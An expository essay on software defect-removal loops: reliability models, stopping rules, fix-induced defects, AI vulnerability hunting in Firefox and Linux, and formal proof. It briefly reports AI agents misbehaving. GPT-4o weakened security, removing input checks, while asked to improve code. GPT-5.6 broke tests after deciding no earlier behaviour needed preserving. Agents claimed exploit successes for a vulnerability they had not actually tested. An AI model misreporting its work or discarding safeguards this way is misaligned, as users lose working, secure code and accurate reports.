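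The same problem arises when people use a program differently from its testers. Suppose testers run 9,900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and all succeed. If real use has the same mix, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If rare cases instead make up half of real use, that limit rises to about 1.5%, or 50 times as high, because the 100 rare tests only justify a limit of about 3% for rare cases. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a method for this kind of adjustment, but the result is only as good as the information about real use.

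Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a team of testers usually makes rapid progress at first and soon reaches diminishing returns. When someone else then tests the program, they often find several important defects quite quickly. In the theory, *k* depends on how much of the range of possible inputs the testers cover, so a tester who explores a different part starts a new curve. Brady and colleagues recommend running different kinds of tests in parallel, since each tester then finds defects more often.

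If a detector finds fewer and fewer defects over time, that is useful evidence that it will find few more, but it doesn't show how many a different detector would find. If a self-improving system builds a better detector in each round, results from earlier rounds may be a poor guide to how many defects the next round will find, even if each estimate of the remaining defects was accurate for the detector that produced it.

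### When to stop testing

Since testing rarely shows that no defects are left, engineers need another reason to stop. In 1988, Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows published an economic rule that compares the cost of further testing with the cost of the defects it would keep from users.

Suppose a week of testing costs $20,000, and a defect costs $10,000 more to deal with after release than before. Testing is worth continuing as long as it finds more than two defects a week. Under the Goel–Okumoto model from the start of this section, the rate falls to two a week after about 16 weeks, when testing has found 80 of the 100 defects and 20 remain. Under the Musa–Okumoto model, the rate takes 29 weeks to fall that far, and testing has found about 118 defects by then.

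In this simple case, engineers can watch the rate of finds and stop when it falls below two a week, whichever model is right. The rule still depends on knowing what a defect costs, and a flat $10,000 is unrealistic if some defects would never trouble a user and others could crash an aircraft.

Some rules for scheduling maintenance or ending testing take account of the harm that failures can cause. Wee's *Optimal Maintenance Schedules of Computer Software* balances the cost of each round of maintenance against the damage per failure, and gives less weight to later costs. Schneidewind's *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (1997) combines reliability predictions with safety criteria and a risk analysis to decide when testing of Space Shuttle flight software could stop.

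Adams concluded that once code had accumulated some hundreds of months of total use, the typical user was better off fixing most newly found defects only when they caused trouble, because many would never affect that user and each fix could introduce a new defect. A system that followed this advice could reach a stable stopping point with many known defects still unfixed.

The economic stopping point also moves when the cost of detection changes. If testing in the example fell to a tenth of its cost, to $2,000 a week, it would be worth continuing until the rate fell to one defect every five weeks. Under the Goel–Okumoto model, this happens after 39 weeks, with two defects left. Under the Musa–Okumoto model, it takes almost seven years, and testers find about 168 more defects than they would have at the original cost.

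## Does repair create new defects as fast as it removes old ones?

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate assumes that engineers repair each defect without adding another. In practice a fix can introduce a new defect, which was one reason Adams advised leaving most newly found defects alone. Whether a find-and-fix loop still ends depends on *r*, the average number of new defects each fix introduces.

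Suppose a program starts with *N* defects, and engineers eventually find and fix every defect, including the ones they introduce. The first *N* fixes introduce *rN* new defects on average, the fixes for those introduce *r*²*N*, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected number of fixes is

*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *r*)

| *r* | Average number of fixes for 100 initial defects |
|---|---|
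| 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | No finite average |

If *r* is 1 or more, the loop may still end by luck. Suppose each fix has a 60% chance of introducing two defects and otherwise introduces none, so that *r* = 1.2. A program with one defect has a two-in-three chance of eventually reaching zero defects. For a program with 100 defects, the chance is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If the chance of introducing two defects is 50% instead, *r* is exactly 1. Every run then ends eventually, but the average number of fixes is infinite.

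New features also bring in defects. Suppose they add 10 a week, and engineers find and fix 5% of the existing defects each week. The number of defects settles at the level where the two effects cancel out:

10/(0.05 × (1 − *r*))

The number of remaining defects would settle at about 267 for *r* = 0.25 and 2,000 for *r* = 0.9. A detector that found 10% a week would only halve these numbers. With either detector, engineers would end up making 10/(1 − *r*) fixes a week, or about 13 for *r* = 0.25, so a steady flow of fixes doesn't show how many defects are left.

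### How large programs age

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied 21 releases of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. The system grew by about 200 modules (separate units of code) per release. According to the curve they fitted, the share of modules that developers had to work on for each release rose from about 14% to about two-thirds.

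They proposed three laws of program evolution:

- **Continuing change:** a system in use keeps changing until it is cheaper to freeze it and build a new one.
- **Increasing entropy:** a system becomes less structured over time unless somebody works to prevent this.
- **Statistically smooth growth:** measures such as size vary from release to release but follow regular long-term trends.

Under the first law, a system stops changing because it is no longer worth maintaining, which doesn't require it to be free of defects.

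The second law suggests that *r* may rise as a program ages, because a repair to badly structured code is more likely to damage something else. Suppose a program has 100 defects. The first fix introduces 0.25 new defects on average, and each later fix introduces 0.005 more than the one before. After 150 fixes, about 43 defects remain and *r* has reached 1. Further fixes make the program worse, and after about 300 fixes in total it has roughly 100 defects again. It would be best to stop after fix 150, even though a detector could still find plenty of defects. Restructuring the code might lower *r* and make further repairs worthwhile.

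Belady and Lehman also included a quantity equivalent to *r* in a model of how a program grows. A team of fixed size has to repair the errors it makes, which leaves a share 1 − *r* of its time for adding modules. In another version, larger programs also produce more errors, so the program approaches a size at which repairs take up all the team's time. If managers cut the team at that point, errors accumulate even if everyone left does nothing but repairs.

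These models show what would follow from a given *r*, but Belady and Lehman didn't measure *r*. Their data on OS/360 are counts of modules and days, not defects.

### How often fixes go wrong

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a fix has a 20–50% chance of introducing another defect. He called the process "two steps forward and one step back", but gave no data for the estimate. If each bad fix adds one defect, 100 initial defects would need between 125 and 200 fixes. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a post on a software developer's blog, quotes a lower estimate from Capers Jones, who wrote that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and over 20% in some very complex and poorly structured programs.

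Purushothaman and Perry studied changes to 5ESS, the software for a large telephone switch, and concluded that roughly 40% of bug fixes introduced more bugs. They assumed that a change was at fault if a later bug fix altered the same lines. Among one-line changes of all kinds, fewer than 4% introduced bugs, although an industry expert had claimed that half of such changes are wrong. An early version of the work, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, covers a subsystem of nearly 2 million lines. The journal version, *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, appeared in 2005.

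Their assumption can make the estimate too high or too low. The later fix may repair a defect that existed before the earlier fix, and a fix that breaks code elsewhere may leave no sign in the lines it changed. The 40% also seems to be based only on changes to lines that somebody later changed again. If so, the share of all fixes that introduced bugs would be lower.

Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined samples of fixes made after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011). At least 14.8–24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which involve several processes running at once, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the files in question made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

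The value of *r* depends on both the share of fixes that are faulty and how many defects each faulty fix adds. Suppose 20 out of 100 fixes are faulty. If each of those adds one defect, *r* is 0.2, but if each adds five, *r* is 1 and the expected number of fixes is infinite. A fix may also be faulty only because it leaves the old defect in place. That adds no defect to the program, but it requires another repair, just as one new defect would.

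Detection also affects the measured share. A defect that nobody has found can't count against the fix that introduced it, so a better detector can make fixes look worse even if *r* stays the same. Engineers can also blame a fix for an old defect. Belady and Lehman assume that engineers must repair some errors before they can detect others, so a defect that appears after a fix may have been there all along.

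Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, come closer to measuring *r*. They looked for cases in which the fix for one regression caused another. Of 1,542 recorded code changes that fixed a regression, 60 also introduced one, so *r* was at least about 0.04 for these fixes. The true value could be much higher, because the count leaves out defects that nobody reported or traced to a particular change, and new defects that weren't regressions.

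Most chains in Linux were short, but they took up a lot of time. One chain of three bugs in a graphics driver took 290 days to resolve, and the driver's main developer wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Across all versions studied, 8.4% of regressions belonged to a chain. In version 2.6.24, chains accounted for 43.6% of the total time it took to fix regressions.

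### Code that a model revises again and again

AI models can make code less secure even when asked to improve it. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code in which experts and analysis tools had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each one ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds, and nothing in the process rejected bad revisions.

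| What the instructions asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Greater efficiency | 124 |
| Unspecified improvements | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

The average number of vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. When the instructions asked for better security, only 27% of rounds produced a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three. GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or misused them, and it added layers of encryption or checks that didn't work together properly.

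The paper's abstract also reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The baseline for this increase is unclear, because the original code had no known vulnerabilities.

Shukla and colleagues don't estimate *r* or report how many vulnerabilities each round removed and how many it added. Three of the four kinds of instruction didn't ask for repairs. The results for new features are closer to the case in which features add defects at a steady rate. But the experiment does show that code can get steadily worse if a loop accepts every change.

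*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar problem in 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o. The degradation rate was 28.6% even when the prompts asked for stronger security. The paper attributes this to the model pursuing several goals at once, so that it may, for example, remove a check on the program's input while improving something else. Both experiments used a model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

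### AI-written patches in large projects

Several studies from 2026 measure how often newer coding agents break something that used to work. *TensorBench* (2026) tested agents on a large framework for computing with arrays of numbers. Claude 4.6 broke at least one existing test with 27.1% of its patches, and Claude 4.7 with 16.1%. The rate for OpenAI's Codex rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in version 5.5, although each version completed more tasks than the last. Getting better at the requested task therefore doesn't guarantee a lower *r*.

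Counting broken tests can lead to a very different conclusion than counting the patches that break them. *TDAD* (2026) gave an agent 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source projects. The agent's patches broke 562 of the tests that had previously passed (6.08%). With a tool that maps which tests a change could affect, they broke 155 (1.82%). But a single task accounted for 310 of the 407 tests saved. The share of patches that broke at least one test rose, which the paper attributes to the agent producing fewer patches. One defect can break hundreds of tests, so neither measure gives the number of new defects.

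AI agents may also break their own earlier work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests on each of 140 projects, without access to their earlier conversations. Regressions accounted for 28% of all failed requests and 44% of the first failures in a series. In 1,111 of the 1,329 regressions, the agent broke a hidden test for an earlier request in the same series.

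In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (code that modifies how a function behaves) that it had added in response to an earlier request. It checked the project's history and found that they were "only just added in the latest commit". It concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned them, which broke two tests.

AI agents don't necessarily break more code than people do. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which could stop other code from working, in 3.45% of 23,333 patches by AI agents and 7.40% of 36,991 patches by people. But some of these changes may have been intentional, and the agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

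Tests also miss some of the defects that repairs introduce. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-written tests checked AI-written patches. Among the patches that passed, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed a separate evaluation. Some of these patches may have failed to fix the original problem rather than caused a new one.

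*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a compiler patch that passed its tests only because a fallback elsewhere in the code happened to catch the error. The patch also deleted part of an interface that later work would need. Damage like this could raise *r* in later rounds, especially if people can no longer understand AI-written code, as Mozilla has warned may happen.

None of these studies of AI-written code estimates *r*. To estimate it, researchers would need to give agents known defects to fix and use an independent detector to count the new defects introduced by each accepted fix. They would also need to repeat this over many rounds, since *r* could rise as the code ages or fall as the agents improve.

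Better detection can lower *r* if the gate uses it to check fixes before accepting them. In the earlier example with *r* = 1.2, 60% of fixes introduced two defects each. If a gate rejected half of those and none of the good ones, *r* among accepted fixes would fall to about 0.86, and 100 initial defects would need 700 accepted fixes on average. If it rejected nine in ten of the bad fixes, *r* would fall to about 0.26, and the average would fall to about 135.

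## What happens when a stronger detector is turned on well-tested code?

In 2026, engineers searched the Firefox browser with a series of increasingly capable AI models and found far more vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker could exploit) than in earlier years. Firefox had already gone through decades of fuzzing and security reviews. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

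The rise began with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports in two weeks. Twenty-two of them described vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025. Some of the less serious bugs were of a kind that fuzzers usually find, but Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed. It predicts a "substantial backlog" of such bugs in other widely used software.

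An early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. If 14 was almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025, the total for that year was a little over 70, and Mythos Preview found about two and a half times as many for a single release.

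### What the April figure measures

Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs fixed in April. That count includes the 271 in Firefox 150 and part of another 111 that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla says roughly a third of the 111 were found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other models, and a third were found by methods such as fuzzing. Outsiders reported the other 41 bugs. Together, outsiders and Mozilla's older methods account for 78 or so, which is more than the total for a typical month in 2025, though some of the outsiders probably used AI as well.

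Mozilla changed more than the model. It had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on its code in earlier years, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. After fixing Anthropic's first batch of bugs in February, it built a system that has a model write and run a test for each suspected bug and discards any it can't reproduce. This system was already finding many new vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 before Mozilla switched models. It also ran on many machines at once, and over 100 people contributed code to the effort. A comparison of February with April therefore reflects all of these changes, and the new model's share of the improvement is unclear.

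Mozilla's monthly figures also count fixes rather than defects. Two of the bugs it describes were 15 and 20 years old, so they were already in Firefox throughout the quiet months of 2025. The April peak reflects how fast Mozilla could fix the backlog that the new detector had uncovered.

### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla drew an optimistic conclusion in April. "The defects are finite", according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, and it will soon be possible to find them all. ("Zero-days" are vulnerabilities that the software's developers don't yet know about.) For any fixed version of Firefox, the first half of this claim is hard to dispute, because a program of finite length has only finitely many places to repair. The second half is much stronger, and Mozilla gives three reasons for it:

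- Firefox has a modular design so that people can reason about whether it is correct. It is complex, "but not arbitrarily complex".
- Mozilla has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't.
- None of the bugs that the models found were beyond the reach of an elite human researcher.

Mozilla infers that future models won't uncover entirely new kinds of vulnerability that people can't understand. The third reason is weak evidence for this. If Mythos Preview is about as capable as the best human researchers, as Mozilla believes, one would expect it to find only bugs that they could also find, whether or not other bugs exist. A more capable model would be a better test.

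A detector that can find every kind of bug can still miss individual bugs. An elite researcher might be able to understand each of 1,000 defects but have time to look for only ten. A model can search for longer, but it can still overlook a defect of a kind it usually finds. Mozilla's engineers acknowledged two weeks later that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox".

In a footnote, Mozilla describes how its argument could fail. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and their bugs may grow more complex as fast as the ability to find them improves, or faster. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep browsers and operating systems understandable to people. Its argument is about software that people have deliberately kept simple enough to check, and a system that rewrites itself may not fit that description.

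Defenders could benefit even if some defects remain. An attacker needs only one vulnerability and can spend months looking for it. Mozilla argues that if models make all such vulnerabilities easy to find, defenders can find them first, and a long search gives the attacker less of an advantage.

### Firefox in the autumn

If the spring clean-up had removed most of the vulnerabilities, the number of fixes should have fallen back towards its old level. This is difficult to check from public figures because Mozilla changed how it reports vulnerabilities. It used to group many internally found bugs under one CVE number, which identifies an entry in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. For example, three CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each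 bug and has released new versions more often since September. They do not continue the series of monthly totals that ended in April.

Firefox 159, released on 27 October, gives some idea of the pace. It fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. Mozilla's team reported 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. Firefox 158 had come out two weeks earlier, and two releases a month of 159's size would mean more than 300 fixes, not far below the April peak. One release can't establish a monthly rate, but even without OpenAI's 41, this one contained several times as many fixes as a whole month in 2025.

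On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model trained to find vulnerabilities. It had found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that it found them "even after further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models". Mozilla assigned the severity ratings, so the result doesn't rest only on OpenAI's judgement of its own product. By then Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the vulnerabilities, Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports.

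The drop from the 180 high-severity bugs that Mythos Preview found in April to these 81 doesn't necessarily mean that the bugs are running out. The two searches may have covered different amounts of code with different budgets, and Mozilla's team had been searching with other models in between. Firefox had also changed, so some of the 81 may have been in new features and others may have come from earlier repairs. If even 4% of April's 423 fixes introduced a defect, that would be about 17 new ones.

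News of serious flaws can be misleading too. *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed two "critical" vulnerabilities in Firefox 152.0.6 in July. Mozilla calls a high-severity bug critical if people outside Mozilla have published it or attackers are using it, even though the bug is technically no worse. These two cases therefore don't suggest that the remaining bugs were getting worse.

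### Sparse or dense?

Security researchers have long argued about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, a security expert, explained in 2014 that fixing a vulnerability noticeably reduces the number left for attackers if vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes practically no difference if they are dense.

The best-known evidence for depletion comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter of whether software spoils or improves with age, followed 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and separated old code from new. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities predated the first version in the study. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time, and the decline was statistically significant but slow, since their median lifetime was at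 least 2.6 years.

This is better evidence than a falling total because it separates old code from new, and developers can't add defects to code they don't change. But the decline was in what people found with the methods of the time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD. People had therefore overlooked it for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for the two decades that followed.

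Results from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, look more like density. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 948 vulnerabilities that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The search ran in mid-October and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per vulnerability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI arrived at the number:

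- A first group of AI agents selected about 7% of the kernel's more than 40 million lines, choosing parts that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach.
- A second group reported 2,308 possible bugs in that code.
- Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these.
- For the most promising bugs, agents produced 1,169 working exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to gain control.
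- OpenAI grouped exploits that relied on the same flaw, which left 948.

An earlier run contains a more unusual hint that vulnerabilities are dense. The agents claimed 200 successes, but in 20 of them, the agent had used a different unknown vulnerability from the one it was supposed to test. If vulnerabilities were very sparse, agents would rarely stumble on a second one. OpenAI later added an independent check to prevent such mix-ups.

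The number of vulnerabilities rose steeply from one OpenAI model to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports a figure for June, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives the result for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system as GPT-6 Cyber:

| Search of the Linux kernel in 2026 | Vulnerabilities with working exploits |
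|---|---|
| June, an earlier OpenAI model | 24 |
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 |
| October, GPT-6 Cyber | 948 |

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also claimed to have found over 400 vulnerabilities of this kind in "a popular operating system kernel", which may not have been Linux.

Maintainers worked to make the kernel more secure between July and October, yet the newer model found more than five times as many vulnerabilities. This is hard to explain if the earlier searches had found nearly all of them. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that Anthropic had also run several thousand scans of the kernel with Mythos Preview. Some of the 948 may be in code added after July, but three months of changes to a small part of the kernel seem unlikely to account for most of them.

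Both sides of the argument could be right, because a program can be running out of defects that one detector can find while still containing many that a stronger one can. Suppose detector A can find 100 of a program's defects, and each scan finds half of those that remain within its reach. Successive scans, each followed by repairs, find about 50, 25, 13 and 6, so the program appears to be running out of defects. A stronger detector, B, can find 400 that A can't, and its first scan finds 200 of them.

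A find-and-fix loop approaches a stopping point only if the number of new defects each successive detector finds shrinks fast enough. If the first detector finds 400 and each later one finds half as many as the last, the total can't exceed 800. If each finds 400, the total keeps growing until the program runs out of defects. In Linux, the number of new defects has grown with each detector so far, although the models tested were only a few months apart and growth can't continue forever in a finite program. The Firefox figures of 14, 180 and then 81 high-severity bugs don't establish whether the numbers are shrinking fast enough.

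### Overlap between detectors

Comparing what two independent detectors find in the same version of a program would help to settle the question. Ecologists use this idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many of the next catch have marks. If one detector finds *n*₁ defects, another finds *n*₂, and *m* defects are on both lists, the estimated total is

*n*₁*n*₂/*m*

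Suppose detector A finds 100 defects and detector B finds 80, 40 of which A also found. A has then found half of B's defects. If A has also found half of the defects B missed, the program has about 200 defects in total.

By the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis of Linux, other developers had already patched 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities and were publicly discussing another 299. So 360 of them, or 38%, were already known. The remaining 588 match the number of previously unknown vulnerabilities reported in Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* and Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

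This is a large overlap by older standards. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a collection of secret vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of such a stock within a year. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because RAND's vulnerabilities had been kept secret and the Linux ones hadn't. Still, the contrast suggests that people searching the kernel in 2026 were often finding the same vulnerabilities.

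Estimating the total also requires knowing how many vulnerabilities OpenAI missed that other people found in the same code. If there were 140, the others would have found 500 in all, and the estimate would be 948 × 500/360, or about 1,300. If there were 1,000, the estimate would be about 3,600.

High overlap can also give a false impression that few defects remain. Suppose a program has 100 easy defects and 900 hard ones, and each detector has a 90% chance of finding any easy defect and a 1% chance of finding any hard one. Each detector finds about 99 defects, and about 81 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 121 defects instead of 1,000. Detectors built on similar AI models are likely to find the same defects easy, so the more alike they are, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that few defects remain.

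OpenAI reported that 30 Firefox issues Mozilla already knew about were more serious than Mozilla had thought. So some of GPT-6 Cyber's findings overlapped with earlier ones, but this doesn't show how many did. Bugs that Mozilla had already fixed also couldn't appear on the model's list. For a fair comparison, both detectors would have to search the same version of the code before anyone fixed its bugs.

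### The age of the bugs

The age of newly found bugs shows whether a detector is finding old mistakes or recent ones. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, has recorded when each of its vulnerabilities entered the code. On average, they had been there about seven years before anyone reported them.

When vulnerabilities typically go unnoticed for years, the code contains many undiscovered ones at any time. Suppose a project adds ten vulnerabilities a year, and each stays in the code for seven years before somebody finds it. At steady rates, about 10 × 7 = 70 vulnerabilities are undiscovered at any time. Now suppose a new detector finds all 70 at once and each new one soon after it appears. The project would find about 80 vulnerabilities in the first year and ten in each later year, and nearly all the later ones would be recent. A sharp fall in the age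 of newly found vulnerabilities would therefore be good evidence that few old ones remain.

The bugs published as examples in 2026 are old. Besides the 15- and 20-year-old bugs in Firefox, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes one that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found in the Linux kernel. But people choose such examples because they are remarkable, so these bugs don't show the typical age. The ages of the 81 Firefox vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Cyber found would be more useful. If most of them date from before April, the earlier models missed them. If most are newer, those models may have found nearly all the vulnerabilities in the old code.

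Counting reports without checking them is much less informative, because the number of reports can rise while the number of defects found stays the same. Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports of vulnerabilities in curl at the end of January 2026, after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the project. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

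On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model*. If he is right, the backlog of known problems is shrinking. Many latent defects could still remain, though, and the next model could make the backlog grow again.

### Scanning the same code again

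The cleanest experiment would be to freeze one version of a program and scan it first with an old detector, then with a new one. Developers couldn't add defects between scans or hide existing ones with repairs.

Two scans with the old detector would show what share of the defects it can find it had already found. Suppose each scan finds 100 defects. If 80 are on both lists, the capture-recapture formula suggests that the detector can find about 125 in total. If only ten are on both, the estimate is about 1,000, and a new detector might find more defects because it searched longer rather than because it is better. The experiment should therefore give both detectors the same budget.

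OpenAI's Linux runs in July and October come close to this because they used the same testing system, but the kernel changed between them. Running GPT-6 Cyber on the July version would remove that difference. Running GPT-5.6 Sol several more times on that version would show how many of the extra vulnerabilities it could have found with more attempts.

The cost of finding each defect would be another useful measure, because it should rise as the defects within a detector's reach run out. OpenAI also ran its system on a hardened kernel that exposes less code to attackers, and found 21 vulnerabilities with working exploits for $32,936. That is about $1,570 each, roughly a fifth more than in the main search. The run was too short to show how quickly the cost would rise if the search continued.

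### Removing defects without finding them

Developers can also prevent whole classes of vulnerability through design. Mozilla had received several reports of attacks that used the same route into a privileged part of Firefox. It changed the design to block that route instead of fixing the reported flaws one by one. When it later reviewed the models' logs, it saw many attempts to use the route, all of which the new design had stopped.

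Programming languages can have a similar effect. Of the 167 vulnerabilities in Firefox 159, 97 were "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. Rust, a language that Mozilla helped to develop, rules out this kind of error in most code. Mozilla has moved parts of Firefox to Rust, but it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older code, so it still has to find these errors there one at a time.

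## Does formal proof bring the search for defects to an end?

Rust rules out one kind of error in most code, whether or not anyone looks for it. A formal proof can rule out every defect, if engineers can write the specification in mathematical terms and prove that the program meets it. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

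A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the program from the first section, which should add up a[1] to a[N], starts with a total of 0 and adds a[*k*] on the *k*th pass through its loop. The claim is that after *k* passes, the total is a[1] + … + a[*k*].

- Before the first pass, the total is 0, which is the sum of no entries, so the claim holds for *k* = 0.
- If the claim holds after *k* passes, the next pass adds a[*k* + 1], so it also holds after *k* + 1 passes.

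The program is therefore correct for lists of any length. The proof fails at the second step for the faulty version, which starts by adding a[0]. Rice's theorem is no obstacle here because the proof deals with one particular program.

However, this proof is about a model of the program in which numbers have no size limit. On a real computer, a 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that number typically gives −2,147,483,648, so the program can still return a wrong sum even though the proof is valid. A proof establishes that no behaviour of the model violates the stated specification. To conclude that the real program has no defects, one also has to rely on the trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without proof, such as the hardware, the compiler and the proof checker.

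### A kernel without known defects in its verified code

The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the size of the task at that point:

| | |
|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly |
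| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, written by hand and checked by machine |
| Work, including design and new tools | About 25 person-years |
| Bugs found in the C code | 16 before verification began in earnest, 144 during it |

The seL4 proof has about 27 lines for each line of verified code. *seL4* reports that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct.

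According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. People have found small defects in every category the proof leaves unverified, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers, and in versions of the kernel it doesn't cover, such as one for several processors. The project is reporting on its own work, but hundreds of tests run for every change to the code, and the defects found outside the proof suggest that the search was able to find them.

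For some versions of seL4, the developers have since also proved that the machine code does what the C code specifies, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

### Compilers under random testing

Yang, Chen and colleagues provide independent evidence about compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

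"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year search that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compiler systems. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs P1 priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. Csmith found six mistranslations in its front end, which had no proof. In one case, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs occurred even though the proof was sound, because it relied on an incomplete formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the limit on the size of a number in a certain instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that didn't fit.

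Csmith tests compilers with random programs. It found bugs in the part that rearranges a program to make it faster in every compiler except CompCert, where it found none there in about six years of processor time. The random programs had no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the test covered only part of the language. CompCert's proof doesn't depend on which programs a tester tries.

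CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front-end code where the bugs had been. A later test version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are verified research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16:

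| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in an example program that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
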